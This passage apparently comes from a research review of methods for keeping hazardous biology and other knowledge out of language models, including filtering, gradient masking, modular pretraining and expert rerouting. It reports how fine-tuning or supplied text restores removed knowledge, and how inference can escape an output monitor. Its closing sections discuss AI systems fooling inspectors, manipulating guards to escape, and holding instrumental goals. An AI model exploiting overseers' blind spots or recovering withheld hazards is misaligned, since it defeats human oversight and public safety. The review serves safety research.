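Every method harmed knowledge of biology more than knowledge of other non-medical subjects. DETER was the most selective, adding about seven times as much error in medicine as in biology. Document filtering harmed biology the least, but it also removed the least medical knowledge.

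These figures exclude the loss of the filtered subject itself, which for the medical filter included symptoms, treatments and immunology. Hazardous biology is a smaller subject, but its keyword list still contained ordinary terms from vaccine research and the study of blood. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests do not cover. They expect better classifiers to reduce the waste.

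### Missed documents and late starts

A filter can make mistakes by keeping text it should remove or removing text it should keep, and both matter. Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabeled some tokens and found that even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing any text that looks even slightly suspicious. With enough training, a model can still learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text, but it performs worse in every area than a model trained with a less aggressive filter.

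Filtering is also less effective when it starts late. When Rathi and Radford began filtering only after 40% of pretraining, the slowdown on medicine was about ten times smaller than when they filtered from the start. A developer who filtered only the last stage of training to save money would therefore lose much of the effect. The result also means that a developer could add the missing subject back at the end at a reasonable cost, and Rathi and Radford suggest making such a version for approved users.

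### Evidence from frontier developers

All of these models are weak by current standards. Even the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* scored 53% on the full WMDP biology test, compared with 72% for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size that Meta released in 2024. The filter therefore had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a frontier model, which is trained on far more text and may infer more from it.

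In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to find and remove whole documents on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. Rathi and Radford cite this work and *Deep Ignorance* as evidence that filtering by document can suppress weapons-related abilities effectively and robustly.

Several frontier developers had also said by 2025 that they filtered harmful material from their pretraining data. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Checking directly would be expensive because it requires training a second model in the same way on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues could train such a model in about five days on 128 processors. A frontier developer would have to pay for a second frontier model, or train filtered and unfiltered pairs of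 small models at several sizes and assume that the trend continues at full scale.

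## Experiments on drawing the boundary by human subjects or by the model's own representations

The filters described so far removed text that people would classify as medicine or hazardous biology. A model may not divide its knowledge into the same subjects. Different subjects share weights, so training on harmless text about cell biology, chemistry or planning can strengthen the abilities that would let the model help with a dangerous virus.

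*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) trained a network to compress images of some handwritten digits, such as 0 to 4, into a short code. The code also held enough information to rebuild, with little error, digits the network had never trained on. People class 7 and 3 as different digits, but both consist of strokes, so a network that can describe strokes can describe either.

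Rathi and Radford acknowledge a similar gap in their own filter. They trained their classifier to find tokens related to medical knowledge, as a proxy for the tokens that improve a model's medical ability. The classifier may remove some tokens that contribute nothing to that ability and miss influential ones that don't look medical. They think the proxy generally works well, since the filtered models did become bad at medicine. But medicine is a fairly easy case because it has a distinctive vocabulary, while an ability such as planning an attack has much less vocabulary of its own.

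### Tracing an ability back to its data

Data attribution starts from something a model can do and looks for the training text responsible. For a single document *z*, the question is how much a measure of ability *f* would change if the developer trained the model again without it:

*f*(θ₋z) − *f*(θ).

θ is the weights after ordinary training, and θ₋z is the weights after training without *z*. Measuring the difference directly takes a new training run for every document, and the web data in *Deep Ignorance* contained about 410 million documents. Researchers therefore estimate it from gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error. Roughly, a document gets a high score if training on it moves the weights in a direction that improves the answers to a chosen set of test questions.

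The method can find documents that a subject filter would let through. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) cites work that traced a model's factual answers to influential documents that never stated the fact. These documents helped in other ways, for instance by mentioning the same person or giving the same kind of fact about someone else.

Acting on the scores is harder. Matlin and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment in which Zachary Coalson and others tried to make a small model less toxic. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text.

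The document scores had mixed up toxic passages with common function words and odd tokens in harmless text. Coalson's group corrected for this by subtracting the influence on non-toxic output and looking for dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2% of the total. Penalising the model for learning those tokens cut toxicity by a factor of four to ten in models of up to a billion weights. The group had to compute the scores only on a model with 160 million weights, because the same tokens worked for larger models trained on the same text.

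This is a good result for toxicity, but it doesn't show whether the method would work on new text. Matlin and colleagues also point out that the method may not beat a token classifier that needs little compute, such as Rathi and Radford's, once the compute used for attribution is included.

The estimates are often poor. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which they corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted the data. The scores of individual documents also don't add up to the effect of removing them all. If a thousand papers teach the same laboratory technique, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each could score near zero even though the model would not know the technique without them.

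Attribution also works badly when a model scores close to chance, because the model has hardly any of the ability being traced. A developer who wants to keep a dangerous ability out of a large model therefore can't learn much from running attribution on a small model that lacks it.

The evidence is more favourable in fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, compared attribution with a safety classifier by removing the 30 training examples that each ranked as most unsafe and then retraining the model. In one setting, removing the examples picked out by attribution produced the safer model.

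### Features found inside a model

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into simpler parts. It approximates an activation vector *x* as

*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *b* is a constant, each *d*ᵢ is a fixed direction called a feature, and *a*ᵢ is how active that feature is. There may be thousands of features, but training keeps nearly all of the *a*ᵢ at zero for any one token. Researchers can then look at the tokens that activate a feature and try to describe what they have in common.

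The obvious way to remove a subject from a model is to turn off the features that represent it. Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy tried this in 2024 with biology features in two of Google's small Gemma models. Setting the features to zero had little effect, so they set them to negative values instead. Doing this to many features at once removed several topics, but with side effects at least as large as RMU's.

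Features have since proved more useful for labelling text. Rathi and Radford used an existing autoencoder with about 16,000 features, built for a nine-billion-weight Gemma model. One language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another classified the description as medical or not. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, Rathi and Radford had about 600 medical features.

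They labelled a token as medical if it activated at least two of these features at four or more standard deviations above their averages. They required two because a general health feature also responds to words from biochemistry. The label then spread to neighbouring tokens that activated any medical feature at all, so that it would cover all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

A small classifier trained on these labels did the filtering, because running a nine-billion-parameter model over all of the pretraining text would have taken too much compute.

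Although the features came from inside a model, the choice of which ones to count as medical depended on English descriptions and an ordinary idea of medicine. When Rathi and Radford instead trained the classifier on labels that a language model had given to whole sentences or documents, the filters were only slightly worse, though they fell further behind as the models grew.

*Concept Influence* (2026) combines features with attribution to rank concepts by their influence on a behaviour. In experiments on fine-tuning data that had made a model malicious, removing the data behind the top-ranked concepts reduced the malice more than removing the data behind concepts ranked by standard influence estimates.

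### Choosing where the model stores what it learns

Gradient routing leaves the hazardous text in the training data and controls which weights that text can change. Normally, each passage updates every weight in the model. If a passage is labeled "virology", gradient routing blocks most of those updates, so the passage changes only a small set of weights that the developer has reserved. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights.

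Cloud and colleagues showed that the effect can spread beyond the labelled text. They trained a language model with 303 million weights and, wherever the next word was "California", let training updates pass through only one number in its middle layers' activations. Afterwards, increasing that number made the model write about California. The number was also linked to Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not restricted the updates for those words.

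They call this absorption. It would help a developer whose labels are incomplete, because related material ends up in the same place even without a label. But training then partly determines where the boundary goes. Deleting that number to remove the model's knowledge of California would also have damaged its knowledge of Texas.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. In each layer of a model with 254 million weights, they reserved one of 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each token separately. They sorted the training text into three groups:

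- Text labelled as hazardous updates only the reserved weights.
- Text confidently labelled as harmless trains the other weights while the reserved ones are switched off, so that the model learns to manage without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole model in the ordinary way.

They tested this on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. Wikipedia's own topic classifier supplied the labels. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less computing power an ordinary model would need to do equally well, so a successful method should have a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else.

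| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters have negative penalties for general knowledge, meaning they improved it, because the computing power saved by filtering went to more text about other subjects. Masking had a penalty of about 5% for general knowledge (the paper also gives 6%).

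The weak filter left the model with as much knowledge of biology as an ordinary model trained with 5% of the computing power. Masking reduced that figure to 1%, but made the penalty in related sciences more than five times as large. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the extra biology knowledge left by the weak filter is, which experiments on models this small cannot show. The strict filter looks like the worst choice, since it removed most of the model's knowledge of related sciences but hardly any more biology than the weak filter did.

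Masking also held up well against fine-tuning. A model unlearned with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology to catch up with an unfiltered model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the masked and strictly filtered models needed 92 million each.

### Missing labels and leakage

Filtering fails quickly when labels are missing, because a model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Shilov and colleagues tested whether masking does better by training models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They deliberately left some of the Spanish unlabelled.

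In one run, the model trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio of the second number to the first, about 0.007, leakage. A filter has a leakage of 1 by definition. For their largest model, with 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled.

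Smaller models leaked more, which suggests that the method might work better in larger models. But a model with 64 million weights is tiny, and English and Spanish are much easier to tell apart than virology and cell biology.

Masking had a drawback here too. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model was about as good at English as a filtered model that had completed 80% of its training. When the researchers also mislabelled some English as Spanish, masking still removed more Spanish than filtering did, unless every Spanish story was labelled. A developer with perfect labels would do better to filter.

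The proposed explanation for low leakage is that the reserved weights learn to predict Spanish early in training, from the labelled text. When the model later trains on an unlabelled Spanish story, these weights are already active and useful, so the training procedure sends much of the correction through them. They get better at Spanish, and the model relies on them even more for the next unlabelled story. The other weights probably learn less because the reserved ones have already removed some of the error.

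Shilov and colleagues found some evidence for this by measuring gradients with the masking turned off. Relative to their size, the reserved weights received much larger updates from Spanish than from English. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, which seems hard to reconcile with so little leakage. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but did not test this.

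In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained a model with labels on only half of the data, using more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They attached a small removable module for each subject to every layer of the model, which had 800 million weights.

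With the modules for the withheld subjects switched off, the model predicted text on those subjects as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. A filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through. These figures are high partly because a model learns much of what it needs to predict specialised text from general text. In a separate experiment with fully labelled children's stories, a properly filtered model reached 65% on a topic it had never seen. Roland and colleagues attribute their method's advantage over filtering to absorption, but say that nobody has yet confirmed this directly.

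### Two versions of one model

A developer who deletes reserved weights can keep a copy of the original model. One training run then produces both a reduced version for the public and the full version that Li and colleagues suggested for approved users. With filtering, the developer would have to train a second model or add the missing subject back afterwards.

The full version, which virologists would use, may still be weak in biology, though. Before Shilov and colleagues deleted anything, their Wikipedia model had a compute penalty of 85% in biology, because biology text could change only the few reserved weights and the model never learned the subject well. Reserving more weights and letting biology text update some of the shared ones lowered this penalty to 30%. But it also left more biology in the public version, which had a penalty of 88% after deletion, compared with 95% for the weak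 filter.

Roland and colleagues had less trouble with this, perhaps because they added new modules instead of giving up part of the existing network. The modules added at most 10% to the weights in use in the affected parts of each layer. The model did about as well as separately filtered models on the subjects it kept and those it lost. One training run produces all 16 combinations of the four modules being on or off. The researchers compared five of these versions, which would have taken five runs with filtering.

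The match with filtering held in models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. The experiments did not test whether it survives the fine-tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which could blur the separation.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

These methods have to be in place when pretraining begins, so they can't be applied to an existing model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move knowledge after the model has learned it. Their method, REX, needs a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

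REX first finds the experts that the model uses more often for hazardous text than for general text. It copies the top eight in each layer and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text can change only the copies, while general text changes only the original experts, with the copies switched off. The router learns to send hazardous tokens to the copies. Finally, the developer deletes the copies and applies a mild form of RMU to clean up the hazardous knowledge that remains. For biology, moving the knowledge took about 210 to 270 million training tokens, far fewer than pretraining a new model takes.

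The researchers used three open models with between 26 and 35 billion weights or a similar design. These are the scores on the WMDP biology questions, where guessing would get 25%:

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies deleted | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Copies deleted, then RMU | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| The same, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
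| Fine-tuned with the copies in place, then copies deleted | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |

Deleting the copies removed only between a sixth and a third of each model's advantage over guessing. The copies did contain some of the biology knowledge, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts from Intern-S2 made almost no difference. But most of the knowledge was in the rest of the model, and RMU had to suppress it there.

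That weakness shows up under fine-tuning. Jin and colleagues report that REX is the only method they tested whose effect lasts, but this applies to fine-tuning by the developer, who first puts the copies back. New hazardous knowledge then collects mainly in the copies and disappears when the developer deletes them again. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the copies. When the researchers fine-tuned that version directly, on ordinary instructions with the life sciences left out, the Qwen3.5 score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, though REX still did better than RMU alone. This is the more relevant test for a company that wants to publish its weights.

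The public version of Qwen3.5 also lost some general ability, scoring 77.2% on MMLU, compared with 82.4% for the original model. The researchers say that deleting the copies lowers the score by less than three points, but they are comparing the public version with the full version, which had already lost about two points. Most of the loss was in related subjects. On Intern-S2, the public version averaged 68.2% in biology and health, compared with 85.8% for a version treated with RMU alone, while the two were only one point apart in other subjects.

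In return, the developer gets a useful full version. After the same fine-tuning, it scored 2.3 to 6 points below the original model on the hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions.

### What people can check

Anybody can read a list of keywords without knowing how the model works. A virologist can object that "microcephaly" should not be on it, and a security official can ask why some other term is missing. The list they agree on may miss the text that matters most, but they can see what is on it.

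Nobody can inspect reserved weights or experts in that way. An auditor can delete them and test what is left, but this has all the difficulties of showing that a model lacks an ability. The best check available is to train a second model on filtered data and compare the two, as Roland and colleagues did. This is expensive, and it compares the internal boundary with one that people drew.

Most of these methods also start from human categories. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's topics, and Jin and colleagues used the papers and code that came with WMDP. Training can extend such a boundary to similar text, and this absorption helps when a virology paper is missing its label.

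It doesn't solve the problem of shared knowledge. Suppose a dangerous ability depends partly on cell biology, which everyone agrees the model should know. Text on cell biology will then train the ordinary weights, even if every label is correct, and what the model learned from it will remain after the deletion. Roland and colleagues accept that perhaps no method can cleanly separate wanted and unwanted abilities that overlap heavily.

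Data attribution is the only one of these approaches to begin with an ability instead of a subject, although somebody still has to choose the test questions. Matlin and colleagues recommend using it to find a property of the text that people can describe, then checking on new data whether removing text with that property has the expected effect. Virologists and security officials could then read and dispute the description, but the paper's worked example is about toxic language, which is much easier to recognise than a passage that happens to make a model better at virology.

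## Experiments on regaining missing knowledge by inference or from supplied text

Even if a filter removed every passage about a dangerous virus from the training data, the model might infer some of the missing facts from related biology, or a user might supply them in the prompt. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

### Inferring a fact that no document states

Out-of-context reasoning means inferring a fact from evidence spread across training documents, none of which states it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues tested for it in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models. They fine-tuned the models on narrow datasets, then asked them about something the data only implied.

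In the main example, the data gave distances and compass directions between "City 50337" and known cities, such as 16,900 km from Sydney, but never named the hidden city or asked for its name. One distance places the city somewhere on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two possible places, and a third identifies the right one. The researchers added noise to the distances and used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not just learn that City 50337 was next to Brussels.

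City 50337 was Paris, one of five cities the researchers hid in this way, with about 5,000 training examples for each. GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. Given a choice of foods, it put 57% probability on the one from the right country, even when the others came from neighbouring countries. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so someone monitoring their output would have seen no sign of the inference before the answer.

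There were five tasks in all. These are the results for GPT-3.5:

| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city it is | Right name 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | The coin's bias | Answers revealed whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8 for 22 of 24 models |
| Functions | Inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | The function's definition | Right for most simple functions |
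| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

The parity task shows how several documents together can reveal a value that no single document does. If one document shows that X1 + X2 + X3 is odd, X1 could still be 0 or 1. If another shows that X2 + X3 is even, X1 must be 1. The coin task needs far more evidence, since it takes at least 122 flips to tell a bias of 0.7 from one of 0.8 with 90% confidence.

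Treutlein and colleagues also tried putting up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model that they had not fine-tuned. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on every task, and essentially failed on locations, coins and parity. The comparison was uneven because the fine-tuned models had seen thousands of examples and the researchers did nothing to improve the prompts. But the result suggests that the fine-tuned models identified the city during training. If they had only memorised the distances and worked out the city when asked, a model given the distances in its prompt should have done better.

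The effect was unreliable. Results varied between training runs and with the wording of the question, and the models struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks tested on both models. On three of these it was no better at the training task itself, so the improvement seems to come from better inference. Even so, Treutlein and colleagues thought that models of the time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, because that would require much more complex inferences from evidence scattered among irrelevant documents.

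### What the model has to know already

The effect was no more dependable in a newer model. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the location and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion weights. They trained adapters, small sets of extra weights, and left the model's own weights unchanged. With adapters in every layer, the model almost never identified the city or the function, probably because it overfitted the training examples. It did well on the function 3*x* + 2 and had some success with cities when they used an adapter in only one well-chosen layer.

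The single adapter added nearly the same vector to the model's activations whatever the text. When Wang and colleagues trained such a vector directly, without an adapter, the model still passed the tests. They suggest that the model already uses a representation of Tokyo, for example, to answer questions about food or countries, so training only has to find a vector that steers the codename towards that representation.

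They call this a "fuzzy hypothesis", and one of their results complicates it. The vectors that training found differed between training runs and looked very little like the obvious vector to add, which is the difference between the model's activations for "London" and for "City 12345".

If the hypothesis is roughly right, the Paris experiment is less alarming for pretraining filtering than it first appears. GPT-3.5 had been trained on a lot of text about Paris and lacked only the link between Paris and a number. A model trained without virology lacks the subject itself, so further training has no existing representation of it to steer the model towards. The Paris result is a better guide to what happens when a filter removes a virus's name but leaves descriptions of it.

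Some of the functions that GPT-3.5 learned to define, such as *x* + 883, had probably rarely appeared in its earlier training, but that training had covered addition and the number 883. A model might be able to work out a hazard in the same way if its training covered the parts.

The possibility that a model will regain missing knowledge also affects how a developer filters by token. Rathi and Radford note that loss masking, which lets a model read medical words without learning to predict them, may still allow it to form useful representations of those words. Replacing the words with placeholders prevents this but leaves the model with less coherent text to learn from.

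### French from ten megabytes

A model can infer missing knowledge more easily when the filter has left some of it in the training data. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about eight million web documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, after removing pages that were not in English. A language detector later found only about 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000. Earlier projects that learned translation from unpaired text had typically used about 500 times as much French. Some of the remaining French was quoted in English pages, occasionally with a translation alongside, as when a writer introduced a joke with "like they say in French".

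Radford, Wu and colleagues were surprised that GPT-2 could still translate a little, as they reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). They put a few example pairs in the prompt and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French to English. This was better than several systems built to translate without paired examples, but the best such system scored 33.5. From English to French, GPT-2 scored only 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary.

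Radford and colleagues credit the better result to GPT-2's command of English. The model needed only a rough idea of what the French meant and could use its English to write the translation. A virology filter has the same problem, because a model that is good at chemistry and cell biology can infer more from a stray paragraph about viruses than a model that knows neither.

A score of 11.5 is far too low for a usable translation. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, and a much larger model would probably have learned more from the same ten megabytes, but this experiment can't show how much.

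### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can test more directly whether a model can work out missing knowledge by training it only on text from before a certain date. Later discoveries should be absent from its data, but researchers already know them. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) described training a 13-billion-weight model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They compared it with a "modern twin" that had the same design and amount of training computation but learned from web pages.

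Digital computers did not exist in 1930, so talkie should know nothing about programming them. The researchers gave old-text and modern models of several sizes a standard set of Python problems, with example programs in the prompt and 100 attempts per problem. The old-text models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct answers were simple one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

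In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but a model with 100 attempts could also find that one-character change by luck.

These models are small by 2026 standards, and their training text was poor. In controlled tests, a model trained on conventional software's transcriptions of old books learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. The small models' weak programming is therefore little evidence of what a frontier-sized model could work out from a clean copy of the same text.

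Levine and colleagues also want to test whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935. They quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. General relativity suits this test because Einstein reached it mostly by reasoning about known physics. A model could not work out the melting point of nylon in the same way, because chemists first made nylon in 1935 and had to measure it.

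Before crediting a model with a discovery, researchers have to be sure that the answer was not in its training data. An earlier, smaller version of talkie clearly contained information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and the 13-billion-weight version contains some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered out documents that looked anachronistic, but later material can still get in when a catalogue gives the wrong date or an old book has a modern introduction. In another project, the standard model also includes some data from after 1900, so *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* starts from a separate base model, according to its model card.

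Testing for leaks is difficult too. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. A model that correctly describes an event from after its cut-off has probably seen later text. As in other capability tests, a wrong answer is weaker evidence that the model has not seen such text.

Another test measures a model's surprise at later writing, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the words that come next. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a study of a classical Chinese model with a cut-off of 1840, found that relative surprise at historical records also rose for models without that cut-off. One of them had been trained on a collection that included the work used for the test. Surprise at later text is therefore weak evidence that a model was not trained on it.

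### Text supplied in the prompt

A model does not need to infer missing knowledge if the user supplies the text. O'Brien and colleagues, who trained the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this using the abstracts of 1,000 papers from their hazardous biology collection. They had another language model write a multiple-choice question about each paper, meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A search tool can supply such text automatically.

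Finding an answer in an abstract tests reading, though, and these questions were designed to be easy once the model had the right page. Good scores on them don't show that a filtered model could read fifty papers, notice where they conflict and plan an experiment as well as a model that learned the subject in training.

O'Brien and colleagues add that someone with a search tool could find the information without the model, so the model would probably offer limited extra help. This argument is convincing for a single abstract, but less so for an agent that can search thousands of papers and pick out the relevant ones for a user who wouldn't know where to start.

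Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's activations on harmful text, worked better here. Models with this protection resisted answering the biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer, so it is a useful addition to filtering. But when an attacker both fine-tuned a model on hazardous papers and supplied the abstract, none of the protections worked, alone or in combination.

A filtered model's ability to use supplied text is useful to a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users connect the model to a database of dual-use research and denying everyone else access to it. Trusted virologists would get back much of what the filter removed, and the company would not have to train a second model. Safety would then depend on controlling access to the database, which is a restriction on affordances.

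How much a model gains from supplied text also depends on what the text contains. *CL-bench* (2026) tested more recent models on learning from material in the prompt. Their success rate was about 6% lower when they had to discover a law from data or work out how a simulated environment behaved than when they were given the rules to apply. A user with a finished protocol would therefore probably get more help than one with a table of raw measurements, but the gap is small. Newer releases do not always do better, as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did 5.6% worse overall than GPT-5.1.

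### Which facts are likeliest to stay withheld

None of these experiments compared different kinds of fact directly, so the ranking that follows is an inference from them.

Mathematics is probably the hardest subject to withhold from a capable model. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a model can prove it without further information about the world, and a computer can check a formal proof without an experiment. A model that can prove theorems nobody has proved before could probably re-prove one that its developer removed. Much general programming is similar, because the model can run its code and see whether it works. Attacking a particular company's private software is different, because a model cannot deduce what is in code it has never seen.

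A laboratory measurement removed from the training data is harder for a model to recover if the remaining data don't predict it. A model may be able to estimate a chemical's boiling point from those of its close relatives, because such properties often follow a pattern. The exact conditions in which one unusual strain of a microbe grows may follow no pattern the model knows, in which case it can only guess them. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' suggestion that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in few documents. However, a model with a search engine can find the measurement if it has been published.

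Tacit skill, which people acquire through practice and seldom write down, is probably the kind of knowledge most likely to stay missing. An experienced technician may see that something has gone wrong with a cell culture without being able to explain how they can tell. If nobody has written such knowledge down, there is nothing for a filter to remove or a search engine to find. The developer can take little credit for this gap, because an unfiltered model would have it too. The gap also isn't permanent, because a user can supply the missing observations one at a time by photographing each failed culture and asking what to try next.

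## Narrow-domain systems: design proposals and what trained models show

Most of the experiments so far began with general training data and tried to keep one subject out of the model. Developers of narrow systems instead train a model on little beyond what one job requires, so it has much less material from which to infer hazardous knowledge that was left out. Several researchers have proposed building very capable AI this way, and some narrow systems already exist.

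### Systems that do not model people

Much alignment research tries to give AI systems a better understanding of people, because a system that doesn't know what people want will struggle to provide it. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant argued for more work on systems that avoid human models. They define a human model as anything in a system that predicts or imitates human preferences, judgement or behaviour, such as a network that predicts whether a person would approve of a plan.

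One of their reasons is that people could check the system's work more reliably. In their example, an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about the inspectors, a design that looks good probably is good. But an AI that has also learned what inspectors like may produce a design that looks good to them without being good. They compare such an AI to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the subject.

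Suppose, for illustration, that half of the AI's designs are good, and the inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. An approved design then has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI learns the inspectors' blind spots and gets 60% of its bad designs approved, that chance falls to 60%, even though the inspectors are as careful as before.

Leaving out human models doesn't entirely remove the risk that a system will fool its developers. Developers who reject a bad design will adjust the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a version that happens to fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker because it acts only when developers revise the system, not throughout training.

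They also argue that a system with an accurate model of people is close in design to one that manipulates them, so a programming mistake could do much more harm. OpenAI made roughly this kind of mistake in 2019, while fine-tuning GPT-2 on human ratings. A change to the code reversed the sign of the reward but kept the text fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers slept through the training and noticed only when it had finished. The same mistake in a system that designs bridges would produce terrible bridges, but not whatever people most dislike, because the system would have no information about what people dislike.

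Garrabrant later gave a reason he considers stronger, which is that a ban on all modelling of people might be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation. Overseers who can examine a system's internals might learn to tell reasoning about physics from reasoning about people, but it would be much harder to tell an honest attempt to understand people from a manipulative one.

If the ban worked, it would limit one route to harm regardless of the system's goals. A system that knows nothing about people can't plan how to talk a guard into letting it out. But it could still design a dangerous virus for a user who asked for one.

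### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, describes a more specific design in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). The developer would train a "STEM AI" only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which partly show what a model is computing, to check that the AI isn't considering anything else.

Hubinger doesn't think choosing the training data carefully would be enough. He thinks the best possible STEM AI would probably have instrumental goals that set it against people. Even a model that reasons only about its permitted subjects could create another model that reasons about others. For example, a system looking for a faster way to solve equations might write a learning program, and the restriction would not automatically apply to what that program learned.

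He sees two ways to deal with this. The developer could try to prevent the model from learning any process that searches for ways to reach a goal, or could allow such processes but make sure they are myopic, meaning that their goals cover only the immediate task. The second option works by shaping the system's goals, so the safety of a STEM AI that relied on it would still depend on those goals. Both options require transparency tools good enough to confirm that they have worked.

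A STEM AI might be very valuable. Hubinger mentions protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses. But it could not help with alignment research, which requires thinking about people, a limitation he says none of the other ten proposals share. He worries that its inventions could make it easier to build other advanced AI systems without making them any safer. A STEM AI that focused on something like whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer) might reduce this problem, but he is unsure whether that would be possible or would help.

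### Human traces and human oversight

Training data without traces of people in it is hard to find. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that a transit system is for people to use, and that even a set of puzzles contains some information about whoever chose them. One critic of their proposal argued that practically every useful concept is implicitly human, except perhaps quantum field theory.

The reply is that developers want to avoid particular hazards, not to keep a system totally ignorant of people. A collection of integrals contains much less information about an inspector's blind spots than a library of novels does. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in computer-generated virtual environments, which should contain less information about people than human text and video. GPT-3.5 identified Paris from scattered distances, but it had already learned a great deal about Paris, and a system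 trained in such environments would have no comparable knowledge of people to build on. This seems a good answer for a system of moderate ability, though nobody can yet say how much information about people is too much.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, argues that developers who want to keep a system from modeling humans have to give up much of the human oversight of its reasoning. If people judge a system only by its results, it may reach them by a method that nobody understands. People can reduce this risk by also giving feedback on its reasoning, for instance by rejecting a suspicious step in a proof that reaches the right answer. But this feedback carries information about how people think, and the system will learn some of it.

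Garrabrant agrees that this is a drawback. He answers that a system with an alien way of doing physics is dangerous because it is hard to understand, while one that has learned from human overseers is dangerous because it is hard to check for manipulation. He isn't sure which is worse and wants researchers to study both.

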